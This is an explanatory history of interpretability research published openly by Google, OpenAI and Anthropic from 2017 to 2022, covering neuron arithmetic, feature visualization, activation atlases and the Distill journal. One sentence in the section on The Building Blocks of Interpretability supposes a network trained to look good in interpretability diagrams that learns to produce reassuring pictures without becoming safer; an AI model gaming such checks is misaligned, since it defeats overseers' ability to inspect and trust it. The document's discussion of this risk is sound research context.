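# Open publishing of interpretability research by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, 2017 to 2022

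## Looking inside neural networks: the basic ideas

Neural networks are the computer programs behind most of modern artificial intelligence, including systems that label photographs and systems that write text. They do arithmetic on very large collections of numbers that nobody chooses by hand. Interpretability is research into what happens inside a trained network and why it produces the outputs it does. Between 2017 and 2022, a small group of researchers published a long series of interpretability studies, first at Google, then at OpenAI, and finally at Anthropic. Chris Olah, the researcher most closely tied to the work, left OpenAI to help start Anthropic. The three companies were competitors, but anyone could read the studies.

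### One neuron, worked by hand

A neuron is the smallest working part of a network. It takes in some numbers, multiplies each one by a weight, adds up the results and passes on a single number, its activation. The size of a weight sets how strongly its input counts. A large input raises the activation if its weight is positive and lowers it if the weight is negative. Most neurons also add a constant, the bias. The image networks in the early studies then change any total below zero to zero, a step called a ReLU (rectified linear unit).

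Suppose a neuron has two inputs, with weights of 1.0 and 1.5, and a bias of −1.6. If the inputs are 0.9 and 0.8, then

activation = max(0, 1.0 × 0.9 + 1.5 × 0.8 − 1.6) = max(0, 0.5) = 0.5

If the second input drops to 0, the total is 0.9 − 1.6 = −0.7 and the activation is 0. If instead the first input drops to 0 and the second stays at 0.8, the total is −0.4 and the activation is again 0. As long as neither input can exceed 1, this neuron activates only when both inputs are present, so it computes a rough "and".

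Training sets the weights. A program runs the network on an example whose right answer it already has, measures the error, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. If the right output for the inputs above were 1, then 0.5 would be too low. Raising the first weight by 0.1 adds 0.09 to the output, and raising the second by 0.1 adds 0.08, so the program raises both and the output climbs to 0.67. The program repeats this procedure, called gradient descent, over a great many examples. Training normally changes only the weights, not which neurons connect to which, as Olah explained when he corrected the host in a 2021 80,000 Hours interview, *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*.

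### From one neuron to a network

A network has layers of neurons, and the activations of one layer are the inputs to the next. In an image classifier, the input and output layers are easy to understand. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) describes the input layer as red, green and blue values for each pixel, and the output layer as a list of labels, such as "labrador retriever", with a probability for each. The layers between them are called hidden layers.

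Most of the early interpretability work examined one such classifier, InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet, which Google built in 2014 to choose among 1,000 labels. In November 2017, Google Research announced an article called *Feature Visualization* and described a steady progression through the network's layers, from edges to textures made of edges, then patterns, then parts of objects. This order emerged during training without engineers specifying it.

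A language model has the same ingredients, but its input is text instead of pixels. It takes a passage split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to every token that might come next. To write, it adds a likely token to the passage and runs again. Modern language models use a design called the transformer, which has extra components for moving information from one position in the text to another. They are also far larger than the image classifiers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-3, which has 96 layers.

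### Why readable weights do not amount to an explanation

An engineer with a copy of the network can print any weight, record any activation, and follow the arithmetic from the first layer to the last. But this complete record of the calculation does not explain why the network answered "labrador retriever" and not "golden retriever".

Neural networks are hard to understand partly because no person wrote the steps they follow. Olah told 80,000 Hours that nobody knows how to write a program directly that classifies images, but people do know how to train a network to do it. In a later talk, *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Olah compared this with ordinary software. A programmer starts with a plan and writes source code that other people can read, which a machine then translates into a binary, the instructions that a processor runs. Training goes straight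 from a goal to the finished numbers, and "there was never anything like source code in the middle". In his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, borrowed another of Olah's comparisons, that such systems "are grown more than they are built". Developers set the conditions for growth, as a gardener does with a trellis, but cannot predict the exact structure that results.

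A weight also means nothing on its own. In a short 2022 note, *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, Olah compared it to the line of code y = x + 5, which is useless to a reader who does not know what x and y are. Similarly, the weight of 1.5 in the worked example connects one unnamed quantity to another. Olah said in the 2021 interview that researchers often studied the weights in a network's first layer because those weights connect to red, green and blue, which everyone understands. Almost nobody looked at weights in deeper layers, where neither end of the connection had a name.

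Neural networks are also hard to understand because of their size. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* puts the number of neurons in an image network in the tens of thousands, already too many for a person to take in. Olah estimated in 2021 that the largest piece of a network researchers had carefully understood contained about 50,000 weights, while the largest language models had hundreds of billions.

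Engineers test whether a network gives good answers, but a test covers only the cases that somebody thought to include. Olah worried about the other cases, and about networks that do the right thing for a wrong reason that no test happens to expose. Before deploying a critical piece of ordinary software, a company can also review every path through the code, as OpenAI pointed out in March 2019 when it announced a visualization method called activation atlases. That sort of review was much more limited for neural networks, and interpretability is an attempt to make more of it possible.

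### Explaining one decision and recovering the algorithm

Researchers have built some tools to explain why a network gave a particular answer, and others to explain the general method it uses to produce answers.

The usual tool for explaining a single case is attribution, which *Feature Visualization* (2017) defines as the study of which part of an example is responsible for the network's response. For a photograph, attribution commonly produces a saliency map, a heatmap that highlights the pixels that did most to cause the label. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* uses a simple form of attribution that multiplies an activation by the rate at which the output rises when that activation rises. For the worked neuron with inputs of 0.9 and 0.8, the scores are 0.9 × 1.0 = 0.9 and 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2, so the second input counted for somewhat more in this case.

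Now let the second input be 0. The total is −0.7, the output is 0, and a small change to either input leaves it at 0, so both inputs score zero. These scores don't show that the output is 0 because the second input is missing. Someone who knew the rule, that both inputs must be present, could explain this case and the previous one, and could predict untested cases. Olah was referring to this limitation in the 2022 note when he described saliency maps as a way of studying a network in the neighbourhood of one data point. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* adds more practical complaints. The meaning of a pixel depends heavily on the pixels around it, a saliency map shows one label at a time, and it leaves out the hidden layers, where most of the computation happens.

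Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study a network's weights and activations to recover the algorithms it has learned. Elhage and colleagues compare this to turning a binary back into readable source code. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) argue that a researcher who understands a small part of a network should be able to predict what will happen when somebody edits its weights. Olah described a stricter test to 80,000 Hours, in which the researcher starts with all the weights at zero, writes in new ones by hand that do the same job, and puts the handmade part into the original network in place of the learned one. An algorithm recovered in this way covers every image but only a very small part of the network, whereas a saliency map covers the whole network's answer on one image.

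### Features, circuits and neurons with several meanings

To recover an algorithm, researchers first need to name its variables. A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as a curve, a patch of fur or a dog's head. In the simplest case, one neuron represents one feature, so its activation is high when the property is present and low when it is absent. Researchers have two main ways to find out which property a neuron represents. They can run many photographs through the network and collect those that activate the neuron most, or they can start from random noise and gradually adjust the image until it activates the neuron strongly. The second method, called feature visualization, has the advantage that everything in the finished image is there because it raised the activation.

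A circuit is a group of features, and the weights connecting them, that together carry out a recognisable computation. OpenAI's *Microscope*, a public website of neuron visualizations, has an example from InceptionV1. Neuron 447 in layer 4c detects cars, using input from a wheel detector and a window detector in layer 4b (neurons 373 and 237). Olah and colleagues report that the weights favour wheels at the bottom of the region the neuron covers and windows at the top.

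The worked example becomes readable in the same way. Call its first input "wheel", its second "window" and its output "car", and the weights of 1.0 and 1.5 with the bias of −1.6 turn into a small piece of reasoning: report a car when there are wheels and windows together. The numbers have not changed. (They are invented, of course, and the real detector has many more inputs, with a separate weight for each position.)

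If every neuron were like this, mechanistic interpretability would be long work but fairly straightforward. Many neurons, however, are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. The standard example is neuron 55 in layer 4e of InceptionV1, which responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cats' legs. Olah and colleagues used feature visualization to check whether the neuron was detecting some subtle property that cats and cars share, and found none. The images showed whiskers and eyes, furry legs, and shiny car fronts as separate things. Polysemantic neurons make weights hard to interpret. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another neuron with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections, too many to consider one at a time. The problem is worse in language models. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues,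 2022) reports that it seems rare for a neuron in these models to match one clean feature.

Olah and colleagues acknowledged in 2020 that researchers disagreed about whether neural networks contain meaningful features. Sceptics held that image networks respond mainly to texture and that apparent "car neurons" were misreadings. In much of what it published afterwards, the group tried to settle the question by examining particular neurons in great detail.

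### The main publications, 2017 to 2022

- 20 March 2017, Google Brain (Google's deep-learning research team) with OpenAI, DeepMind and YC Research: Carter and Olah (2017), in *Distill*, announce an independent online journal of that name for clear, interactive explanations of machine learning.
- 7 November 2017, Google: *Feature Visualization*, on making images that show what each part of InceptionV1 responds to.
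- 6 March 2018, Google Brain: *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, which combines feature visualization with attribution. Olah and Satyanarayan (2018) introduced it on Google's research blog.
- 6 March 2019, Google and OpenAI jointly: activation atlases, which map what many neurons represent in combination. Carter (2019), in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, gave Google's account.
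- 10 March 2020, OpenAI: *Zoom In*, the opening essay of a series in Distill called the Circuits thread. It makes three broad claims about features, circuits and their recurrence across networks.
- April 2020, OpenAI: Microscope. InfoQ (2020), a software news site, reported that it covered every significant layer and neuron of eight image models.
- March 2021, OpenAI: *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, on neurons that respond to a photograph, a drawing and the written name of the same thing. OpenAI compared them with neurons that neuroscientists had found in the human brain.
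- 22 December 2021, Anthropic: *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, which carries the approach over from image networks to very small language models.
- 8 March 2022, Anthropic: Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, study a component of language models that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts what followed it.
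- 14 September 2022, Anthropic with a co-author at Harvard: *Toy Models of Superposition*, on how a network can store more features than it has neurons, a likely cause of polysemantic neurons.

Competing companies do not ordinarily share their research, but OpenAI's announcement of March 2019 briefly explained why it considered interpretability safe to share, saying that "working together on safety-relevant research helps us all". This assumes that the findings improve safety more than performance, yet an engineer who learns how a model works may also learn how to build a stronger one. It is also unclear whether rivals used the published research or whether the methods mostly spread as the same few people changed employers. By 2025 Amodei was urging Google DeepMind and OpenAI to put more resources into interpretability, and in the same essay he warned them that Anthropic would try to turn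 it into a commercial advantage.

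## Distill, a journal run by researchers from several labs

Until 2021 the group published most of its interpretability work in Distill, a free online journal of machine learning. Distill articles were web pages, so readers could change an algorithm's settings inside the text and watch what happened. Chris Olah and Shan Carter, who both worked at Google Brain, founded and edited the journal. They intended it for clear explanations of any part of machine learning, and it probably published so much interpretability work because that was the editors' own field. The first articles appeared in September 2016, and the journal formally launched on 20 March 2017.

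On launch day, Olah (2017) announced an end to the deep-learning articles on Olah's personal blog. Readers had opened them more than two million times, and most had taken between 50 and 200 hours to write. Olah still admitted to feeling insecure about this work, because explaining other people's discoveries seemed to count for less than making new ones. Olah and Carter responded with the idea of research debt, which is that when researchers rush out results without explaining them, the field becomes tiring for everyone else to follow. A journal could treat explaining as a proper academic contribution, and might draw more people into doing it.

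### Backers and a prize

OpenAI, DeepMind and YC Research (the research arm of the start-up investor Y Combinator) joined Google in announcing Distill. The journal's steering committee included Andrej Karpathy from OpenAI, Shakir Mohamed from DeepMind and Michael Nielsen from YC Research. DeepMind belonged to Google's parent company, Alphabet, so OpenAI was the only one of the three that competed with Google to build leading AI models.

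The editors were unpaid volunteers who ran the journal on top of their research jobs. The backers' donations funded a prize that was legally separate from the journal. According to Distill's prize page, the initial endowment was $125,000, from Olah, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jeff Dean of Google, DeepMind and Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. Olah and Open Philanthropy each gave $25,000, with Open Philanthropy's share coming from its programme on risks from advanced AI. Open Philanthropy hoped to encourage a culture of fully understanding machine-learning systems, and to meet researchers who might also write clearly about AI risk. It also thought that clear explanation could improve interpretability over time, but said this was "not a major consideration" in the grant.

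Distill planned to give prizes of $10,000 every year from 2018 for clear work published anywhere. In August 2018, Distill's editors (2018) reported in *Distill Update 2018* that they had received 59 submissions but had not given an award. They had no good way to judge some entries, which were lecture series many hours long, and they also blamed their own perfectionism. They hoped to choose a winner by Thanksgiving, but the prize page doesn't list one.

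### An "adapter" for academic credit

In *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019), the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger explained that Olah wanted Distill to be an "adapter" between machine learning's system for rewarding research and a different style of research. Machine-learning researchers are hired and promoted largely for their conference papers, which reviewers tend to judge by whether a method beats the previous best score on a standard test. A careful study of what an existing network has learned does badly by that measure.

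Distill accepted explanations, visualizations and interactive diagrams, and it had the features by which universities and libraries recognise a journal, including peer review, a serial number and a listing in Google Scholar. The editors wrote on Distill's overview page that without such a venue, authors often had to write a "proxy paper" about unusual work to get any credit, which meant doing the job twice. The editors turned away articles already published elsewhere in much the same form, because they did not want anyone to mistake a Distill article for the blog post that accompanies the real paper.

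The journal also gave people from different organisations a place to publish together. Olah argued that a personal blog always gives its owner most of the credit, while a company's blog excludes outside collaborators and often plays down the individuals who did the work. Distill listed the authors and their affiliations at the top, as an ordinary paper does. The preprint server arXiv was equally neutral, but it only hosted PDFs. Neutrality mattered most when the authors' employers were rivals. If the 2019 article on activation atlases, written jointly by Google and OpenAI researchers, had appeared on one company's site, readers might well have taken it for that company's work. Olah was also able to keep editing the journal and publishing in it after he moved from Google to OpenAI.

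### From submission to web page

To submit an article to Distill, an author first created a repository on GitHub, a website where programmers store code and track changes. The repository held the article as a web page built with Distill's template, and it could stay private during review. The editors warned that an outstanding article often took more than 100 hours to write and illustrate.

An editor first decided whether the article suited the journal, usually within one to four weeks. If it did, the editor recruited outside reviewers, and the review stage took roughly one to three months. Reviewers used a worksheet to score the article from 1 to 5 on criteria such as writing, diagrams, support for the claims, frankness about limitations and ease of replication. An article did not need new results, since a better explanation of old ones counted as a contribution.

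Reviewers posted their comments as GitHub "issues", the discussion threads programmers normally use to report bugs. When the editors published an article, they made its repository public, including the discussion between author and reviewers. Readers could then open their own issues. If an author ignored a serious one, the editors could display it in the article's margin.

Every article carried a Creative Commons Attribution licence, which allows anyone to copy and adapt a work, even for profit, if they credit the authors. A rival lab could therefore reuse the text and diagrams without asking. Several articles also linked to notebooks, which are web pages that run code, and readers could sometimes start a new experiment in minutes without installing anything. By August 2018, more than 6,000 people had opened a notebook, about 3% of those who had viewed the articles that linked to them.

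The editors later tried a looser format called the thread. For example, *Thread: Differentiable Self-organizing Systems* collected short articles by invited researchers, published one at a time and interspersed with critical comments from experts in neighbouring fields. OpenAI's Circuits series also used this format.

### Readers, citations and hours of editing

In their 2018 update, the editors reported more than a million readers and 2.9 million views since the launch. Distill's papers averaged 23 citations, which would have put the journal in the top 2% of those in a standard index. The editors called the comparison somewhat unfair, because it is easier to publish mostly influential work when a journal publishes very little.

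Distill published very little. ML Anthology, an index of machine-learning papers, lists 43 articles over six years, excluding the editors' own announcements: 4 in 2016, 5 in 2017, 3 in 2018, 8 in 2019, 13 in 2020 and 10 in 2021.

Each article took a lot of work. Few researchers could also design interactive diagrams, so the editors taught them, which took 20 to 80 hours per article by their 2018 estimate. In *The Paths Perspective on Value Learning*, Greydanus (2020) reported that writing and review each took about twice as long as for a conference paper. Greydanus restarted the draft from scratch a couple of times, but praised the editors' teaching and recommended the experience.

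In August 2018 Distill's editors stopped promising to mentor authors and said they would judge only complete articles, as submitted. Some authors had faced slow and indecisive reviews, and the editors were badly overstretched. They still helped authors, though generally for fewer hours.

### Editors who published their own work

In June 2018, the publishing executive Kent Anderson argued that Distill looked like a house journal of Google in *Has Google Become a Journal Publisher?*, a post on the publishing blog The Scholarly Kitchen. Of the 26 people who had written for Distill, 21 worked at Google, which also owned the web address. Carter and Olah had called Distill an independent organisation, but Anderson found no sign that it existed as a separate legal body, and the editors did not answer emailed questions. Distill's page for librarians names the publisher only as the "Distill Working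 Group", researchers based mainly in San Francisco.

Anderson also wrote, mistakenly, that 12 of the 26 authors had been editors. Only three had (Olah, Carter and Arvind Satyanarayan, who became an editor two months after publishing an article), and Anderson had counted each of them once per article. The correct count is not much better for Distill, because Olah or Carter had co-written seven of the first ten articles, according to the author lists on its front page. Olah went on to co-write about half of the journal's 43 articles.

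The education writer Stephen Downes dismissed the attack, replying that The Scholarly Kitchen was largely an advocacy blog for publishing companies and that researchers already took Distill seriously. Both points may be fair, but neither resolves the conflict of interest.

Distill's editors wrote in their 2018 update that conflicts of interest came up often in such a small community. Until then, they had found independent editors for the affected articles through the steering committee. From August 2018 they had a formal procedure in which an "acting editor" from the research community, at arm's length from the authors, took over the article and was named in the public review log. The regular editors still chose the acting editor, which left some doubt about that person's independence.

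*Distill Hiatus* (2021), which announced the journal's suspension, contains the editors' fuller reply. They pointed out that few people care about both machine learning and interactive explanation, so the people who edit such a journal will also write for it. They considered the editors' articles a strength of Distill, and said the criticism had led them to hold back several that they believed were valuable to readers. This explanation is reasonable, but it also concedes that Distill depended on very few people. The companies had given it their names and some prize money, but a few enthusiasts did the work, and most of the early ones were at Google.

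### Why the editors stopped

On 2 July 2021, Distill announced a one-year break that might become indefinite. Olah, Nick Cammarata, Sam Greydanus and Janelle Tam drafted the announcement.

The editors no longer believed that publishing in a journal changed how institutions treated unusual work. In their experience, open-minded institutions took a good article seriously wherever it appeared, while conservative ones ignored it even in Distill. They had also come to think that authors mainly lacked the time and the rare mixture of scientific and design skill that such an article demands, rather than a venue. This was their impression after several years, and they cited no survey of hiring or promotion. The citation figures from 2018 don't settle whether the journal made a difference, since the same articles might have done equally well on a plain website.

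Distill's editors also found that mentoring authors conflicted with judging their articles. An editor would spend weeks helping an author and then have to accept or reject the result. Help often came too late, after the author had settled the article's basic structure. Editors spent 50 hours or more on some early articles, and authors sometimes offered them co-authorship in return. That would have been a fair reward, but it would have made the editor a judge of their own work and given the critics another example.

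Several volunteers burned out, which the editors attributed partly to conflicting goals and partly to unsustainable standards. By 2021 their reviews had become about as slow as an ordinary journal's. The editors also worried that Distill's existence might discourage someone else from starting a better version. They considered handing it over, but felt protective of what they called its quirkiness and preferred to preserve it as it was. Oderinwale (2025) noted in *Distilling Research at Scale* that no successor had appeared. Each article had needed a visualization expert, a web developer and a subject specialist, and in Oderinwale's view the team never made its methods easy enough for others to copy.

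### The case for self-publication

The editors now recommended that authors publish most articles themselves. A stand-alone website could be as neutral as a journal. David Ha and collaborators had already shown this by using Distill's free template to publish an article on "world models" at its own web address, where it belonged to no single author or institution. Self-publication was also fast and let authors choose any format.

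Giving up the journal also meant giving up its peer review. The editors acknowledged that review can catch errors, filter out weak papers, and push groups at different institutions to answer each other's criticism, but they doubted that it did these things well enough to justify the effort. Most papers have only a handful of interested readers, the same people journals ask to review them. When authors instead ask colleagues for comments on a draft, the authors have every reason to move quickly and the colleagues want to help. The editors would have kept formal review for important or disputed papers. Distill had once published six comments on a much-debated paper about images that fool classifiers, together with the original authors' responses. From discussions of this kind, the editors had learned that reviewers work far harder when they think a paper matters.

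This argument is weakest for researchers who have few expert colleagues. A researcher at OpenAI or Google could easily find several experts to read a draft and already had an audience, while a student at a small university might have neither. The editors said they wanted to support junior researchers in better ways than journal review, but did not say how.

Distill could still publish papers already under review, and in September 2021 it published two introductions to neural networks that work on graphs. As of June 2026, its front page listed no later articles, and the journal was still on indefinite hiatus and closed to submissions. By then, Olah's new group at Anthropic had long been publishing on its own website.

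## Feature visualization and activation atlases: joint work by Google and OpenAI

Three Distill articles from 2017 to 2019 relied on feature visualization, the technique of making an image that strongly activates a chosen part of a network. *Feature Visualization* (2017) explained how to make such images legible, *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) used them to explain individual decisions, and the 2019 article on activation atlases used them to map whole layers. Google researchers wrote nearly all of the first two articles, and the third was joint work with OpenAI.

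### Gradient ascent on an image

During training, a program holds the examples fixed and adjusts the weights. In feature visualization the weights stay fixed and the program adjusts the image. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019), a survey of the method, writes the goal as

x* = arg maxₓ a(θ, x)

Here x is an image, θ stands for the network's weights, and a is the activation of the chosen neuron. The solution, x*, is the image that produces the highest activation.

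Nobody can try every possible image, so the program climbs in small steps, a procedure called gradient ascent. It starts from random noise. For each pixel, it calculates how fast the activation would rise if the pixel's value rose, and then it shifts all the pixels a little in the direction that helps:

x ← x + η × ∂a/∂x

The term ∂a/∂x is the full set of those rates, called the gradient, and η sets the step size. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) points out that the search can be expected, at best, to reach a local maximum, an image that no small change would improve. A very different image might activate the neuron more.

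The neuron from the earlier worked example had weights of 1.0 and 1.5 and a bias of −1.6. With inputs of 0.9 and 0.8, its activation was 0.5. While the neuron is active, its two rates are its weights, so a step with η = 0.1 adds 0.1 to the first input and 0.15 to the second. The inputs become 1.0 and 0.95, and the activation rises to 0.825. The step is the same for a neuron deep inside a network, but the program has to work backwards through every layer between the neuron and the pixels to find the rates.

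Researchers at the University of Montreal published the basic idea of feature visualization in 2009. A version of it became famous in 2015 with Google's DeepDream, which turned photographs into psychedelic scenes full of eyes and animals.

A researcher also has to decide what to maximise. InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, so it applies the same weights at every position in the image. Each detector therefore has one copy per position, and together these copies make up a channel. *Feature Visualization* maximised a whole channel for most of its pictures. A researcher can also maximise one of the 1,000 output labels, but *Feature Visualization* reports better results from raising the label's raw score than from raising its final probability. The easiest way to raise a probability is often to make the other labels less likely, which reveals little about the label of interest.

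### Constraints that keep out the noise

Gradient ascent alone fills the image with fine, meaningless patterns that activate the neuron strongly but never occur in photographs. These patterns seem closely related to adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to fool a classifier. Part of the cause is that some layers skip positions or merge neighbouring ones, which leaves a checkerboard pattern in the gradient. "Feature Visualization" says that the rest of the cause is not fully understood.

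Most research on feature visualization has been about constraints on the image. A program can blur the image at every step, or penalise differences between neighbouring pixels, although this suppresses real edges along with the noise. It can also shift, rotate or rescale the image slightly at random before each step, so that a pattern has to keep the activation high despite these changes. A stronger constraint is to train a second network on real photographs and have it generate the image. These pictures look the most realistic, but a viewer can't tell which details come from the network under study and which from the generator.

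The largest technical contribution of *Feature Visualization* was to have the program adjust the strengths of the coarse and fine waves that add up to the image, rather than the pixels themselves. The program scales the waves so that fine detail does not dominate, and it treats colours in a similar way. The pictures looked much better and emerged sooner. *Feature Visualization* left open whether the change only sped up the search or also led it to different images.

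"Feature Visualization" gives the exact settings used to make its images. The program took 2,560 steps for each image. At every step it padded the image by 16 pixels, shifted it by up to 16, rescaled it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees, shifted it again by up to 8 pixels and cropped off the padding.

"Feature Visualization" (2017) argued that an image built from noise to activate a neuron shows what the neuron detects more reliably than the photographs that activate it most, because photographs mix causes with things that happen to accompany them. If those photographs all show dogs on grass, the neuron might be detecting the dogs or the grass.

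However, photographs show variety, and a single optimised image can mislead. One neuron in layer 4a produced an image that looked like the top of a dog's head with both eyes. When the researchers generated several images at once and added a term to the objective that pushed them apart, some had no eyes, and fur texture seemed a better description of what the neuron detected. Photographs broadly confirmed this, including one of a spoon with a texture and colour close to dog fur. However, the extra term sometimes introduced unrelated details, such as eyes, just to make the images differ.

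The three authors, Chris Olah, Alexander Mordvintsev and Ludwig Schubert, all worked at Google. Mordvintsev wrote the code behind the experiments and had earlier found that balancing the frequencies in the gradient greatly improved the pictures. Olah worked out a possible explanation and refined the method with him.

### What the network detected in one photograph

*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* had seven authors. Olah, Mordvintsev, Schubert, Shan Carter, Ian Johnson and Arvind Satyanarayan were at Google, Satyanarayan as a visiting researcher. Katherine Ye was at Carnegie Mellon University, so the technology blog Eponymous Pickle (2018) introduced the article as work by researchers from Google and CMU.

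The main tool in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* was the semantic dictionary. A program runs a photograph through InceptionV1, lists the channels that activate most at a given position, and shows each one as a feature visualization instead of a number. For a photograph of a Labrador retriever, the list included pictures that resembled a floppy ear, a dog's snout and fur. The article avoided captions because words lose detail. For example, InceptionV1 has several floppy-ear channels, which seem to differ in the droop and length of the ear and in what surrounds it.

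A semantic dictionary lists what the network detected, but not how much each detection affected the output. "The Building Blocks of Interpretability" added attribution to show this. Its diagrams assigned credit to channels instead of the pixels used in ordinary saliency maps, so a reader could see how much the floppy-ear channel had raised the score for "labrador retriever". Readers could also trace a channel back to the earlier channels that contributed to it.

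Hundreds of channels at hundreds of positions are still too many for a person to examine. The researchers used matrix factorization, a standard mathematical method, to sort neurons that were active together into a few groups. These groups apply to only one photograph, so the program has to compute new ones for each photograph.

The authors raised two doubts about their diagrams. Neurons might not keep the same meaning from one image to another, and some were polysemantic. Attribution methods were also unreliable, although the authors trusted them more between neighbouring layers, where the relationship is close to linear. They also warned that a network trained to look good in such a diagram might learn to produce reassuring pictures without becoming any safer.

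### Making an activation atlas

An activation atlas gives an overview of a layer by mapping the combinations of neurons that occur in practice. The dictionary covers only one photograph, and a feature visualization covers only one neuron or channel. Neither gives an overview of the layer, partly because neurons usually act in combination. Carter and four co-authors compared neurons to letters of the alphabet, from which a reader learns much less about English than from its common words.

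To make an activation atlas, the researchers ran InceptionV1 on a million random photographs from ImageNet, the collection it was trained on. From each photograph they took the activations at one random position in the chosen layer, leaving out the edges. This gave them a million lists of perhaps 512 numbers each, with one number per channel.

A program called UMAP then placed every list as a point on a flat map, with similar lists close together. A million points are too many to look at, so the authors drew a grid over the map and averaged the lists inside each cell. Finally, they used feature visualization to make a picture for each average. The target is now a whole pattern of activations instead of one neuron. If v is the averaged list and h is the list that the new image produces, the program maximises

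(h · v)ⁿ⁺¹ / (‖h‖ ‖v‖)ⁿ

The product h · v is larger when h is larger and when its proportions are closer to those of v. Dividing by the lengths of the two lists puts more weight on the proportions, and a higher n increases that weight. The researchers found that the formula helped, but they did not fully know why. They also labelled each cell with the class that its activations supported most.

The atlas of layer 4c, about halfway through the network, has animal heads in one corner. Fur and the backs of four-legged animals are below them, followed by legs, bare ground, beaches and open water. People, printed text and fruit have their own regions. Atlases of successive layers show how the categories develop. Layer 4a has one vague area for mammals, while 4b separates animals from people. Sand and water are separate in 4c, but by layer 5b the network has a combined pattern for a sandbar.

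An atlas takes between a few minutes and several hours to compute, and 100,000 activations were often enough. It shows only patterns that occur in the sampled photographs, and its appearance depends on the grid size and UMAP's settings. Atlases are also hard to compare, even when they come from slightly different versions of the same model, so the authors considered them inadequate for helping researchers improve a model from one version to the next.

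### Noodles, baseballs and the 93% figure

The researchers also made atlases that compare two labels. These keep only the activations that matter for either label and arrange them from left to right by which label they support. In the comparison of "frying pan" with "wok", most of the differences were sensible. OpenAI noted that frying pans looked more squarish, and woks rounder and deeper. But the wok side also clearly showed noodles. The network had apparently learned to use the food as evidence about the pan, and the researchers suspected that the training photographs had more noodles in woks than in frying pans.

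They tested this by pasting a small picture of noodles into the corner of frying-pan photographs, which fooled the network 45% of the time.

OpenAI's announcement also gives a success rate of 93% for the best of the other attacks that people designed from the atlases, but does not specify which attack it was. These attacks exploited detectors that respond to two different things. For example, the atlas for "great white shark" included something that looked like a baseball, because one detector responded both to red stitching on a ball and to a shark's white teeth and pink mouth. Pasting a baseball onto a photograph of a grey whale changed the label to "great white shark", and a larger baseball changed it to "baseball". Similarly, the network used a steam-locomotive detector to pick out scuba divers' air tanks.

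Typical results were well below 93%. Schubert tested ten patches, each on 1,000 photographs of the relevant class, and the patches changed the label to the intended one about two times in five. Choosing the best corner and size for each photograph raised this to about one in two. The authors also compared the patches with random noise to check that they were not working merely by covering the object.

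These tests are good evidence for the atlases, because a person looked at a picture, predicted a specific mistake, and could have been wrong. They don't show how often an atlas would reveal a fault, because the authors chose their examples, found that many comparisons produced no usable patch, and tested only one network. Patches that a computer designs to fool a network work far more reliably than those found with an atlas.

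### Five authors at two companies

Carter, Johnson and Zan Armstrong of Google wrote the article with Olah and Schubert of OpenAI. Carter did most of the writing and experiments. Armstrong worked on the interactive diagrams and the text, and Johnson inspired the original idea. Schubert provided technical help and the patch statistics. Olah made "essential technical contributions," in the article's words, and wrote substantial parts.

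Four of the five researchers had written *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* together at Google a year earlier. Olah and Schubert had since changed employers, so this was more one group continuing its work after some members had left than two rival groups coming together. It was still an explicit collaboration, since both companies put their names to it and announced it on the same day. Carter, writing for Google, credited "colleagues at OpenAI".

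In its announcement, OpenAI thanked Christian Howard for helping with coordination on Google's side. Howard had also helped publicise the 2018 article, so the coordination may have mostly concerned the announcements. Phillip Isola, a computer-vision researcher who did not co-write the article, was its acting editor at Distill. Google released notebooks that let anyone make an atlas, alongside the existing Lucid software library.

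### Photographs against synthetic images

The atlas article tested the pictures by using them to attack a network. A more basic test is whether a person who has seen a feature visualization can predict what will activate the neuron. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues ran this test at the University of Tübingen for *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020). They used the 2017 method on InceptionV1 and thanked Olah for clarifying details over Distill's online chat.

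Each participant saw reference images for one channel, nine that activated it strongly and nine that activated it least. From two new photographs, they then chose the one they thought would activate the channel strongly. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. With synthetic reference images, ten participants were right 82% of the time, so the visualizations were informative. With ordinary photographs as references, which the researchers included only as a baseline, participants were right 92% of the time. They were also more confident, and about 3.7 seconds faster on correct answers.

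In a second experiment with 23 participants, the gap was wider, at 72% against 91%. Participants who knew about convolutional networks did no better than those who didn't. Results also didn't differ significantly between channels picked for the 2017 paper as especially clear and channels picked at random, which counters the suspicion that published examples make the method look better than it is.

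Borowski and colleagues deliberately made the task easy by taking the two new photographs from opposite extremes of activation. The design also favoured photographs over synthetic images in one respect. If a neuron detects dogs and the photographs that activate it most show dogs on grass, a participant can choose the correct new photograph by looking for grass. Borowski and colleagues replied that explanations should concern how networks behave on natural images, which is fair if the aim is to predict behaviour on ordinary photographs. However, this doesn't settle the 2017 claim in "Feature Visualization" that synthetic images are better at isolating causes.

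*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports a test that comes closer to this question. Participants saw two copies of the same photograph, each with a different part hidden behind a square, and judged which copy would activate the unit more. The copies were otherwise identical, so participants had to know which part mattered. Among 174 participants, the type of visualization significantly affected the chance of a right answer. The comparison included the 2017 method and a group who saw no visualization, but all the units came from the output layer, where each one stands for a known label.

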